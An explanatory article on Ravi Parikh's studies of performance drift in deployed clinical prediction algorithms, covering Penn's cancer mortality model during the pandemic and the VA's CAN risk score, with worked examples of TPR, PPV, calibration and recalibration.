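# Ravi B. Parikh on performance drift and the monitoring of deployed clinical algorithms

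## The cancer mortality algorithm and how its accuracy is measured

Ravi B. Parikh is an oncologist and researcher at Emory University who studies what happens to predictive algorithms after hospitals start using them. His teams tracked two such algorithms. One predicts death in patients with cancer, and the other, the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, ranks more than five million US veterans by risk. Both showed performance drift, meaning that they did their job less well over time. The teams argue that clinical algorithms need audits, monitoring and updates after release, and that regulators should set the standards.

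Parikh says on his website that he treats patients with prostate and bladder cancer and leads a research group called the Human-Algorithm Collaboration Lab. He came to Emory from the University of Pennsylvania and the veterans' hospital in Philadelphia, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Parikh named new medical director of Winship Data and Technology Applications*. The cancer algorithm dates from his years at Penn.

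Penn's oncologists wanted such a tool because doctors are poor at judging how long their patients will live. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in which oncologists correctly identified fewer than half of the patients who would die within six to twelve months. A doctor who is too optimistic may put off the serious illness conversation, a structured talk with the patient about prognosis, goals and wishes for care. Most patients with cancer die with no such conversation on record.

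### From health record to text message

In *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* (2019), Parikh, Manz and colleagues used the electronic records of 26,525 adults who visited 11 Penn oncology sites between February and July 2016. They turned each record into 559 variables: age and sex, counts of diagnosis codes for 31 groups of conditions, and summaries (first, last, lowest, highest and so on) of the 100 most common laboratory results from the previous 180 days. They replaced missing counts with zero and missing test results with the median, so a patient without recent blood tests had typical blood values in the training data.

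The outcome was death within 180 days of the visit, which 1,065 patients (4.0%) suffered. The team trained three kinds of model on 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest. The one that Penn went on to use is a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees. A decision tree sorts patients by yes-or-no questions (is the latest albumin result below some value?) and assigns a number to each group at the end. The first tree gives a rough estimate of risk. The software then works out how far that estimate misses for each training patient, fits the next tree to the errors, adds a fraction of it to the running total, and repeats:

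$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \nu\, h_m(x)$$

Here $x$ stands for the patient's variables, $h_m$ is the newest tree and $\nu$ is the fraction. The final total $F$ is the log-odds of death, which the formula $1/(1+e^{-F})$ converts into a risk between 0 and 1. Seven of the ten variables the Penn trees used most often were blood-test results, and the most used was the latest level of albumin, a blood protein.

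Penn built the algorithm into its records system in 2018, according to *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization* (Parikh, Liu and colleagues, 2021). Every Thursday morning it predicted the mortality risk of each patient with an oncology appointment the following week. In the trial that Manz and colleagues ran in 2019, clinicians got an email the same day telling them how many serious illness conversations they had held in the past four weeks and how they compared with their peers. The email linked to a list of up to six of the coming week's highest-risk patients, all with a predicted risk of at least 10%. On the morning of the appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to consider a conversation, unless the clinician had opted out for that patient.

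The algorithm flags patients above this 10% threshold as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used the same threshold to measure drift.

### Accuracy in a thousand invented patients

Suppose the algorithm scores 1,000 patients, 50 of whom die within 180 days. It flags 100 patients, and 30 of those die.

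| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the algorithm had flagged (30 of 50, or 60%). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the outcome whom it flagged (70 of 950, or 7.4%). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome (30 of 100, or 30%). Most flagged patients survive despite the low FPR, because survivors outnumber deaths nineteen to one. Plain accuracy, the share of all patients whom the algorithm sorts correctly, is nearly useless here, because an algorithm that flagged nobody would reach 95%, compared with 91% for this one.

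All of these figures depend on the threshold, but AUC ("area under the curve") does not. It is the chance that a random patient who died had a higher score than a random patient who survived, with a tie counting as half. In the example, that is the share of the 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs in which the patient who died has the higher score. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures only how well the scores rank patients. Calibration is the agreement between the predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If the 100 flagged patients have an average score of 30%, calibration in that group is good, since 30 of them die.

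If every score is halved, a patient at 18% drops to 9%, and one at 60% drops to 30%. The patients' ranking stays the same, so all 47,500 comparisons come out as before and AUC does not change. But a fixed threshold of 10% now catches only patients whose old score was at least 20%. If 40 of the original 100 patients meet that test and 18 of those 40 die, TPR falls from 60% to 36%, and the algorithm misses 32 of the 50 deaths instead of 20. FPR drops to 2.3% and PPV rises to 45%, so anyone who watched only those two figures would conclude that the algorithm had improved. A calibration check would catch the fault, because the original 100 patients now have an average predicted risk of 15%, but 30 of them still die.

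If the clinic had instead flagged the top tenth of its patients, the usual cutoff for the CAN score, halving the scores would not have changed the list, because the patients' ranking would have stayed the same.

AUC can also stay nearly constant in real data while other measures worsen sharply. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, a study of deaths after surgery at one hospital, reports that the trade-off between PPV and TPR worsened drastically while the AUC of its gradient boosting models barely changed.

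### The algorithm's record before the drift study

The gradient boosting model reached an AUC of 0.87 on the 2016 patients the team had held back for testing. When Parikh and colleagues set it to flag the riskiest 2%, its PPV was 49.4%. A conventional logistic regression with 34 variables did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.86 and a PPV of 44.7%. The boosted model also systematically underestimated the risk of death.

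A harder test followed in March and April 2019, when the algorithm ran in the records system without showing clinicians its scores. Physician's Weekly reported the results. Of 24,582 patients at 18 practices, 4.2% died within 180 days. The AUC was 0.89 overall and ranged from 0.74 for brain and nerve cancers to 0.96 for breast cancer. At a threshold of 40%, the algorithm flagged 2.5% of patients. Of those flagged, 45.2% died within 180 days (the PPV), compared with 3.1% of those not flagged.

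Three years after its training data, the algorithm still ranked patients well. The PPV, however, applies only to a 40% threshold, which the later prompts did not use. The published percentages imply that this threshold caught only about 27% of the deaths. At a 10% threshold, Parikh and colleagues report a TPR of 67.2%. In an editorial quoted by Physician's Weekly, John Kang of the University of Washington and co-authors objected to the low TPR and noted that about half of the flagged patients survived past 180 days. They thought the algorithm was better suited to prompting conservative steps, such as a conversation, and doubted that it would transfer easily to other hospitals.

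Accounts of the algorithm's calibration disagree. Physician's Weekly reports that it overestimated risk above 10%, but Manz, Chivers and colleagues called it well calibrated up to 40% in an earlier conference abstract on the same project, *Prospective validation of a machine learning algorithm to predict short-term mortality*. Neither account fits the underestimation in the 2016 data. The highest scores had also risen by 2019, when slightly more than 2% of patients scored above 40%. In the 2016 test, 2% scored above about 15%. Death rates were nearly equal in these two groups, so Penn most likely deployed a differently tuned version. A 10% cutoff may not select the same kind of patient in two versions of a model.

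Any version of the algorithm would miss some deaths. Parikh and colleagues traced the weekly scores of 3,280 patients who died, and for 36.1% of them, predicted risk typically stayed low until about 30 days before death. This is partly because health records contain little about how patients feel. In *Development of Machine Learning Algorithms Incorporating Electronic Health Record Data*, Parikh, Hasler and colleagues (2022) added patients' own reports of symptoms and quality of life to a separate logistic model and raised its TPR at the 10% threshold from 61% to 67% at Penn's main cancer clinic. A TPR well below 100% is therefore normal for such a tool, and drift means a fall from that level.

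Good predictions help little if clinicians ignore them. Manz and colleagues tested the prompts in a stepped-wedge trial, in which all clinics start with usual care and switch to the new practice in random order. Nine Penn clinics, merged into eight groups, began in June 2019. Two groups switched after four weeks, and two more switched every four weeks until all eight had the prompts by week 17.

In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) followed 20,506 patients over 40 weeks. Clinicians recorded a serious illness conversation at 3.4% of visits by high-risk patients under usual care (59 of 1,754) and at 13.5% with the prompts (510 of 3,765). Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or a similar drug treatment in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%, but hospice enrollment,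 intensive care and deaths in hospital did not change significantly.

The fourfold rise probably overstates the prompts' effect somewhat. Usual care came earlier, so a general trend toward more conversations could account for part of the rise. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5, which fell to 2.62 (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 3.72) after Manz and colleagues adjusted for clinic group and period. That is still a large effect. It is unclear how much of it is due to the algorithm, because clinicians received the scores, peer comparisons and text messages as one package, and conversations also became more common with patients whom the algorithm had not flagged (from 0.9% of visits to 3.0%).

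The trial also shows how the 10% threshold performed in use. By the end of follow-up, 795 of the 2,261 high-risk patients had died, as had 622 of the 18,245 others. These counts give a TPR of 56%, a PPV of 35% and an FPR of 7.7%, close to the invented example, although these deaths were not limited to a 180-day window. Penn then extended the prompts to all its oncology practices (Raeke, 2023, *Machine learning-triggered reminders improve end-of-life care for patients with cancer*).

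### Why performance drifts, and the repairs

An algorithm like Penn's is a fixed formula, and its performance drifts because the conditions around it change. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, the study of the CAN score, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) name shifts in patients' characteristics and in the rate of the outcome as the two primary causes. They add that new technologies can change how the inputs relate to the outcome, but they did not measure this effect.

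Covariate shift is a change in the data fed into an algorithm. The patients may be older or sicker than before, or clinicians may record less about them. Clinicians recorded less at Penn during the pandemic, when Parikh and colleagues saw fewer blood tests and fewer flagged patients.

A change in the outcome rate can change PPV and FPR even if the algorithm ranks patients as well as before. If 40 of the 1,000 patients die instead of 50, and the algorithm still flags 100 patients, including 60% of those who die, it correctly flags 24. PPV falls from 30% to 24%, and FPR rises slightly to 7.9%.

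The link between inputs and outcome changes when, for instance, a new drug lets patients with metastatic cancer live longer. Their records look the same as before, but the algorithm, which learned from earlier patients, now overestimates their risk of death. In practice, the inputs and their link to the outcome change together, as in a lockdown. Before the lockdown, a patient without recent blood tests may have been well enough not to need them, but during it, such a patient may be very sick and afraid to come in.

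Recalibration, the lightest repair, adjusts an algorithm's output scores without changing the algorithm itself. A common method is Platt scaling, which feeds the old score $s$ (here the log-odds of death) through a logistic curve:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + b)}}$$

Analysts choose $a$ and $b$ so that the new risks fit the outcomes of recent patients as closely as possible. In the halved example, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.8$ would turn a score of 9% back into 18% and one of 5% into about 10.5%, which restores the old list of flagged patients almost exactly. As long as $a$ is positive, the order of patients cannot change, because a higher score $s$ gives a higher $as + b$, and the logistic curve turns a higher $as + b$ into a higher risk. Platt scaling therefore doesn't change the AUC or which patients fall in the top tenth.

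Moving the threshold is even simpler. In the example with halved risks, lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% flags the original 100 patients again, but a clinician who looks at the predicted risks will still see half the correct values.

If the algorithm ranks patients wrongly, neither of these repairs will help, and it needs retraining, which means refitting it on newer data. Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. But the size of a shift is only a rough guide to which repair is needed. Halving every score is a drastic shift, yet recalibration with two fitted numbers corrects most of it. A modest change in which patients get blood tests could disrupt the ranking in a way that recalibration couldn't fix.

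Recalibration and retraining must also rely on patients whom the algorithm scored at least 180 days earlier, because nobody knows whether a 180-day prediction was right until that time has passed. By contrast, the number of patients it flags each week and the number who arrive without recent blood tests are available immediately.

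## One cancer center before and during the pandemic

When the pandemic reached Philadelphia in March 2020, Penn's algorithm was scoring almost 10,000 oncology visits a month. Clinics moved many of those visits to telemedicine, and more patients had no recent blood tests. Parikh and colleagues posted a preprint on the consequences in March 2022 and published a journal version in November.

They took 237,336 encounters, in person or by telemedicine, that 34,666 patients had at 18 Penn clinics in 2019 and 2020. The months up to February 2020 served as the baseline, and June to December 2020 as the later pandemic period. They left March to May 2020 out of the before-and-after comparison, so that the stay-at-home orders had time to take effect. The preprint gives these figures:

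| | Jan 2019–Feb 2020 | Mar–May 2020 | Jun–Dec 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 141,969 | 27,582 | 67,785 |
| Flagged as high-risk | 35.0% | – | 28.2% |
| Mean predicted risk | 13.2% | 12% | 11.0% |
| Died within 180 days | 7.4% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| No preceding blood tests | 17.7% | 19.8% | 24.1% |
| Telemedicine | 0.01% | 20.0% | 26.4% |
| TPR, first encounter | 58.8% | – | 42.3% |
| TPR, random encounter | 71.5% | – | 59.8% |

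Patients' age, race, insurance and number of other illnesses barely changed. Parikh and colleagues also call mortality similar across the periods, although it fell by one percentage point.

### The sudden drop and the older trend

To separate a sudden change from a trend already under way, they used an interrupted time series. This method fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. In its standard form the model is

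$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 (t - t_0) X_t$$

where $Y_t$ is the figure for month $t$ (say, the percentage of encounters flagged), $t_0$ is June 2020, and $X_t$ is 0 before the pandemic and 1 from June 2020 on. The monthly trend before the pandemic is $\beta_1$. The level term, $\beta_2$, is the gap in June 2020 between the new line and the point the old line would have reached. The slope term, $\beta_3$, is the change in the monthly trend.

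The level change in the share of encounters flagged was a drop of 6.7 percentage points, but the share had already been falling by 0.26 points a month before the pandemic. From June 2020 it rose by 0.83 points a month.

Those two slopes matter more than the preprint's summary suggests. Parikh and colleagues do not project the old trend forward, but a rough calculation from its average of 35.0% gives about 32.3% in June 2020 and 30.7% in December. The new line starts at about 25.7% in June and also reaches 30.7% in December. By this estimate, the gap was large in the summer but had closed by the end of the year, and about half of the 6.8-point difference between the two averages would have appeared if the earlier decline had continued. The preprint does not explain that earlier decline.

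### Which patients the TPR describes

A drop in flags could simply mean that fewer patients were close to death. Parikh and colleagues therefore made TPR their main measure, hypothesizing that patients who used less care would get scores that were too low. They took each patient's first encounter in a period and calculated what share of those who died within 180 days had a score above 10%. TPR fell from 58.8% (95% confidence interval 55.8% to 61.9%) to 42.3% (36.8% to 47.8%). With a random encounter for each patient instead, it fell from 71.5% to 59.8%.

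According to the detailed methods, the team included only patients who appeared in one of the two periods but not both, which complicates the comparison. Patients in the later group therefore had no Penn oncology visit between January 2019 and February 2020. Most were probably new to the clinics, and new patients tend to have sparse records in any year. The baseline group includes established patients whose records were already full when the study began. Judging by the patient counts, the later TPR was calculated from at most 7,057 people, fewer than a third of the 21,961 whom Penn saw in those months.

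So part of the fall may come from comparing newcomers with a mixed group, which would have produced a gap even without a pandemic. The random-encounter figures should be less affected, because some test results have accumulated by a patient's third or fourth visit. They show a smaller fall, 11.7 points instead of 16.5, and are probably the better measure of the drift.

### How much the missing blood tests explain

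Parikh and colleagues name fewer blood tests and more telemedicine as contributors to the drift. To check whether testing had fallen below the expected level, they fitted a LASSO regression, which drops weak predictors, to the baseline data and used it to predict from patients' characteristics who would have tests. It predicted tests before 81.2% of later encounters, but the actual share was 75.9%, so the change in patients accounts for little of the shortfall.

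Missing blood tests strongly affect the score. In the later period, encounters without preceding tests had a mean predicted risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for the rest. The middle half of the untested scores lay between 1.2% and 1.4%, so without blood values the algorithm could hardly distinguish patients at low risk of death from those at high risk.

The published averages allow a test of how far this goes (the arithmetic is not in the preprint). With the later mix of encounters, the mean risk is

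$$0.241 \times 1.5\% + 0.759 \times 14.0\% \approx 11.0\%$$

which matches the reported figure. If the share without tests had stayed at 17.7%, it would have been

$$0.177 \times 1.5\% + 0.823 \times 14.0\% \approx 11.8\%$$

Missing tests thus account for roughly 0.8 of the 2.2 points lost. The other 1.4 points come from patients who had tests, whose mean score fell from about 16% to 14%. The preprint's yes-or-no measure of testing cannot show whether these patients had fewer tests each or were less ill. The drop also includes the older downward trend.

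The share of encounters without tests grew by 6.4 points. By the same reasoning, if dying patients lost tests at the same rate as everyone else, missing tests could have lowered TPR by at most 6.4 points, well short of either measured fall. They could explain the whole fall only if dying patients lost tests much more often than others did.

Navathe and Parikh argued in an essay for Slate that sicker patients avoided hospitals during the pandemic, so their records contained less data. But untested patients may also be healthier. In their earlier study of risk trajectories, Parikh and colleagues found that patients whose deaths were hard to predict had fewer clinic visits near the end and better performance status, a rating of how well a person manages daily life. The preprint doesn't report the death rate among untested patients in each period, which would settle the question. If that rate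 stayed near 1.5%, their low scores were correct.

Telemedicine explains less. In the later period, telemedicine encounters had a mean risk of 10.3% and in-person encounters 11.2%. Even if every remote visit had scored like an in-person one, the overall mean would have risen by only about 0.2 points, and some of that overlaps with the missing tests. (A figure caption in the preprint puts the telemedicine mean at 12%, but only 10.3% is consistent with the overall average.)

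Parikh and colleagues support their explanation partly by ruling out others. Scores dropped suddenly, which would be unusual for an algorithm that was merely aging, and the patients' recorded characteristics were much the same. They acknowledge that the data came from one institution and lacked performance status and the extent of each patient's cancer, and that changes in either could have lowered the number of flags. They may also have missed some deaths in the later period, but they expect that counting those would lower TPR further, because the algorithm was flagging fewer people.

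Later descriptions state the cause less carefully. Pandemic PACT's *Addressing Algorithmic Unreliability and Dataset Shift in EHR-based Risk Prediction Models*, the public summary of a grant to Likhitha Kolla, attributes an underprediction of risk in patients with advanced cancers to reduced testing. But the preprint has no breakdown by cancer stage, and when Kolla and colleagues took the shifted inputs out of the veterans' algorithm, its drift did not shrink.

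### What the journal version adds

*Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the version in the Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association, has a more moderate abstract than the preprint. It reports a "substantial and sustained decline" in the identification of high-risk patients and still names the blood tests as a possible contributor. But it adds that calibration and overall discrimination (which AUC measures) "did not markedly decline". The preprint gives no AUC for the pandemic months.

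The preprint's averages support the statement on calibration, at least in its crudest form. Before the pandemic, the mean predicted risk was 13.2% and patients died within 180 days of 7.4% of encounters, so the algorithm overestimated risk by a factor of about 1.8. In the later period, the figures were 11.0% and 6.4%, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.7. Predicted risk and the death rate fell by similar proportions.

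The TPR can fall while the AUC stays stable, for example if every score is halved. If the patients' ranking stays the same, those who lose their flags are the least risky of those flagged, so the number of deaths caught should fall by a smaller fraction than the number of flags. Flags fell by 19% and the random-encounter TPR fell by 16%, which is just about compatible with an unchanged ranking. The first-encounter TPR fell by 28%, which is not compatible unless the patients differ, and the selection of newcomers means that they do.

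The two versions are therefore fairly consistent if the smaller fall in TPR is the right one. The algorithm still ranked patients about as well as before, but fewer of those who died crossed the threshold. The missed flags matter more to a clinician who relies on text messages, since a patient with a predicted risk of 8% triggers no prompt however well the algorithm ranks patients. Lowering the threshold for a few months may have been a simpler fix than retraining. It would have restored many of the lost flags, though not those for dying patients whose predicted risk stayed at 1.4%.

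### Two figures that reached the public

In May 2022, Navathe and Parikh wrote in *How the Pandemic Made Algorithms Go Haywire* that the algorithm had become 30 percent less likely to identify a sick patient who needed a timely conversation. That is a fair rounding of the preprint's main result, a 28% relative fall in the first-encounter TPR, from 58.8% to 42.3%. The random-encounter analysis gave a relative fall of 16%, which the essay did not mention.

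*Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022), New America's reprint of the full text, also gives rising death rates as a reason algorithms failed, citing a 40 percent increase across the country. Rising death rates cannot explain what happened at Penn, where the recorded death rate fell.

In January 2025, KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* described the algorithm as "7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die", and attributed this to a 2022 study. Neither TPR in the preprint fell by 7 points. The closest match is the 6.8-point fall in flagged encounters, which doesn't measure accuracy, since it would also fall if patients were healthier. The most likely explanation is that KFF Health News mistook this figure for a fall in accuracy. If so, it understated the loss in TPR.

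Parikh also told KFF Health News that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to start the conversation with patients who needed it. The figures support this, since about 4,300 of the later period's encounters came within 180 days of a death, and a TPR lower by 11.7 to 16.5 points means that roughly 500 to 700 more of them went unflagged. However, several of these encounters could involve the same patient, and a prompt often doesn't lead to a conversation. In the trial by Manz and colleagues, the prompts added a recorded conversation at about one in ten high-risk visits. At that rate, 500 to 700 missing flags would mean about 50 to 70 missing conversations.

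### Other hospitals' models in the same months

At other hospitals, the pandemic sometimes had the opposite effect on alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool for detecting signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The daily share of inpatients with an alert rose from 9% to 21% between the third week before each health system's first Covid case and the third week after it. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained.

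Navathe and Parikh cite this as an example of a model that could no longer distinguish sicker patients from healthier ones. But Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they note that canceled operations and sicker remaining patients can explain the higher share of patients with alerts. Their study shows that the workload from a model's alerts can change within weeks, but it does not show whether the alerts were wrong.

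A closer comparison comes from City of Hope, a cancer center in California, where a gradient boosting model predicted death within three months but clinicians did not see its scores. Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues report in *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* (2022) that the model's AUC across all patients fell in late spring 2020 and rose again over the summer. Among 2,041 patients with metastatic tumors they saw no clear pattern over time, perhaps because that group changed little. One useful difference from Penn's design is that the model made a new prediction only when new blood results came in, so a patient who skipped tests kept an old score instead of receiving a falsely reassuring new one.

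The surgical models in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* came from a university hospital in Munich. The AUC of the boosted model trained on pre-pandemic data fell from 0.951 at baseline to 0.914 in April and May 2020, then rose to 0.944 by the second wave. The area under its precision-recall curve, which summarizes the trade-off between PPV and TPR over all thresholds, fell by half and then also recovered. Only 22 patients died in those two months, so the estimates of both drops are imprecise.

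In a later Munich study, *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) trained 269 models on data from before the pandemic. The models' mean AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.87 in April and May 2020, while the death rate did not change significantly. The researchers tried giving older data less weight, training only on the last six months and rescaling the inputs, but none of these prevented the loss. The result is less firm than the number of models suggests, because all of them were tested on the same spring patients, and so on the same few deaths.

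Parikh and colleagues conclude that health systems should consider retraining such algorithms with data from the pandemic. But when the Munich team added the first wave to the training data, the new boosted model did worse in the following months than the old one would have done, with an AUC of 0.907 against 0.931. The confidence intervals overlap, and first-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data, so the retraining may not have caused the difference. Even so, *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* sensibly warns that a model refitted to a temporary disruption may be out of date by the time it goes live, and proposes running the old and new versions side by side for a while. At Penn, the flagged share was back on its old trend by December 2020, so a model retrained on that summer's data would have faced the same risk.

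Another approach is to avoid inputs that depend on how often patients come in. Çınar and Adalı (2026), in *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality*, built a model for lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, that uses only what US cancer registries record at diagnosis, such as age, tumor size and spread. They trained it on 87,281 patients diagnosed from 2018 to 2021 and tested it on 22,012 diagnosed in 2022. It reached an AUC of 0.840 and flagged 81.6% of those who died within a year, a modest gain over the 75.4% caught by flagging every patient with stage IV disease. But the training data already included two pandemic years, so the test contained no shock like that of spring 2020, and no clinic uses the model yet. A model of this kind also can't provide a fresh score before every visit, which is what made Penn's useful.

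## Five years of a national risk score for veterans

The CAN score's top tenth always contains a tenth of patients, so it does not shrink when scores fall, as Penn's list of flagged patients did. In August 2025, Kolla and colleagues, with Parikh as senior author, reported on the score's performance across the Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans. They used 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million people. PPV fell from 18.3% in the first year to 14.3% in the last. Their tables suggest that the score still ranked veterans about as well as before, and that PPV fell because fewer veterans were hospitalized or died.

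### What the score predicts

The VA developed the original score from the records of more than 4.6 million patients who had a VA primary care provider on October 1, 2010. *Predicting risk of hospitalization or death among patients receiving primary care* (2013) reports an AUC of 0.81 for hospitalization or death within 90 days. That outcome occurred in 3.4% of all patients and 22.6% of those at the 95th percentile of predicted risk. Most events were hospital stays, since only 0.7% of patients died.

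CAN now consists of six models that predict hospitalization, death, and either of the two, each over 90 days and over one year, according to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023). The VA updates the scores weekly. *A machine learning approach to identify distinct subgroups of veterans at risk* (Parikh, Linn and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 1,000 clinicians, care managers and other staff looked up scores at least 5,000 times a month. Parikh said in HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI* that the VA uses the score both for decisions about individual veterans and for placing resources such as new facilities and care programs.

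Kolla and colleagues studied the 90-day model for hospitalization or death in version 2.5, which the VA trained on 2016 records and released in January 2019. It is a logistic regression, a simpler formula than Penn's sum of trees:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

Here $p$ is the predicted risk. Each $x$ records a fact about the patient, usually as 1 for yes and 0 for no (for example, whether they had more than two hospital admissions in the past year), and each $w$ is a fixed weight. The VA then ranks all patients by $p$ and converts the ranks to scores from 0 to 99. A score of 90 or more puts a veteran in the top tenth by predicted risk.

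The formula handles some missing data more carefully than Penn's algorithm did. It puts veterans without a recent albumin test in a separate "no result" category, whereas Penn's filled in a typical value. But the formula still counts an unknown pulse or blood pressure as normal.

### Three comparisons and the year between them

For each year from 2016 to 2020, Kolla and colleagues took the last score in December and checked the outcome the following March. They recalculated all the scores with version 2.5's original weights, so any change had to come from the patients, their care or their records. The first three Decembers came before the version's release, so those results show how the formula would have performed. Clinicians were using it only in the last two.

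Kolla and colleagues made three comparisons to separate gradual change from the effect of the pandemic. They compared December 2016 with December 2018 to measure gradual change, December 2019 with December 2020 to measure the pandemic's effect, and December 2016 with December 2020 to measure both together. Where they give no yearly figure for PPV, TPR or FPR, the figure below is calculated from their published shares of true and false positives.

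| December score | Outcome rate | Mean predicted risk | PPV | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 3.7% | 18.3% | 48.4% | 8.5% |
| 2017 | 3.88% | 3.8% | 18.7% | 48.2% | 8.5% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47.4% | 8.5% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 3.9% | 15.7% | 50.2% | 8.7% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 3.7% | 14.3% | 48.0% | 8.8% |

Over the whole period, PPV fell by 4.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.1) and FPR rose by about 0.34 points (0.1 to 0.6). TPR did not change notably, and the AUC remained stable. Calibration worsened in the groups with the highest predicted risk. Between 2016 and 2018, no measure drifted significantly.

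In the pandemic comparison, PPV fell by 1.4 points (0.5 to 2.4) and TPR fell by 2.2 points (from a fall of 4.9 to a rise of 0.3). Kolla and colleagues equate the fall in TPR with 3,534 fewer veterans correctly flagged. That fall may well be real, because they calculated their intervals from samples of one million patients, which makes them wider than the full data would. But it followed a rise of nearly three points the year before and left TPR close to where it had started.

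The largest change came between December 2018 and December 2019, a period that neither of the two short comparisons ("gradual" and "pandemic") covers. The outcome rate dropped from 3.89% to 3.13%, and PPV fell by 2.7 of the 4.0 points it lost overall.

The fall in PPV is also hard to attribute to Covid. The 90 days after a late-December score end in late March, so the lockdowns could have affected only about the last two weeks, or a sixth of the window. Even if admissions and deaths had stopped completely for those two weeks, that would not quite account for the outcome rate falling by a fifth. Kolla and colleagues' summary that pronounced changes occurred during the pandemic therefore fits the shifts in the inputs better than the fall in PPV.

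### A rarer outcome lowers PPV by arithmetic

When an algorithm flags a fixed share of patients, its PPV depends on only two other quantities:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{TPR} \times \text{outcome rate}}{\text{share flagged}}$$

The numerator is the share of all patients who were flagged and had the outcome. In 2016 the formula gives 48.4% × 3.76% / 9.99%, or 18.2%, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding. Kolla and colleagues do not take the next step, but their numbers allow it. With TPR held at 48.4% and only the outcome rate changed to its 2020 level,

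$$\text{PPV} = \frac{48.4\% \times 2.97\%}{9.99\%} \approx 14.4\%$$

The observed value was 14.3%, so the lower outcome rate alone accounts for nearly all of the fall. The slightly lower TPR accounts for about a tenth of a percentage point.

The same arithmetic accounts for the rise in FPR. Because the list has a fixed length, each place that no longer goes to a veteran who has the outcome goes to one who doesn't. Holding TPR constant gives an FPR of 8.8% in 2020, which matches the observed rate.

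The case is less one-sided for the pandemic year alone. The drop in the outcome rate from 3.13% to 2.97% would have lowered PPV from 15.7% to about 14.9%, which accounts for 0.8 of the 1.4 points. The remaining 0.6 points reflect the dip in TPR. If the pandemic damaged the ranking, it lowered PPV by roughly that amount.

Even a perfect algorithm, which would have placed every veteran with the outcome in the top tenth, would have seen its PPV fall from about 38% in 2016 to about 30% in 2020. CAN's PPV was just under half of that maximum in both years. To keep its PPV at 18.3%, CAN would have had to rank veterans much better, with a TPR of about 62%.

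Some measures improved for the same reason that PPV worsened. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who avoid the outcome, rose from 97.8% to 98.3%. Based on the published percentages, the number of veterans the score missed fell from about 108,000 to about 85,000.

The most quoted number from the study is Kolla and colleagues' estimate of 18,288 more false positives by the end of the period, which is about 4% of the roughly 470,000 false positives in 2020. Parikh told HMP Global Learning Network that clinicians were increasingly flagging veterans who were not then hospitalized and did not die, but the number of flagged veterans stayed at about 550,000 throughout.

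### The search for a cause among the inputs

Kolla and colleagues also looked for covariate shift. For each input, they calculated a standardized mean difference, which is the change in the input's average divided by its standard deviation, and counted 0.1 or more as a large shift. This threshold is low, since a yes-or-no input just reaches it when the share of patients with a "yes" goes from 50% to 55%.

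Nineteen inputs changed markedly between 2016 and 2020. They included veterans' priority status for VA care, office visits, telephone consultations, hospital admissions and days in hospital, as well as albumin, blood urea nitrogen (a kidney test), blood pressure, pulse and breathing rate. Diagnoses and prescriptions hardly changed. Most of the shifts appeared between 2019 and 2020, as one would expect when visits become remote.

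To test whether these shifts had caused the drift, the team refitted the model on 2016 data, first without any of the suspect inputs and then leaving out one category at a time. The drift did not shrink on any measure.

The abstract nevertheless describes demographic, utilization and laboratory variables as significant contributors to drift. In a post reprinted in OncoDaily's *Ravi Parikh* (2025), Parikh lists the shifted inputs first and the falling outcome rate second, but the evidence supports the opposite order. A shifted input can lower the PPV of a fixed top tenth only by worsening the ranking, which would also lower TPR, and TPR fell by less than half a point over the full period. Kolla and colleagues point out that the inputs probably changed in unison, so those left in the model may have carried some of the same shift, but any resulting drop in PPV would still have come with a drop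 in TPR.

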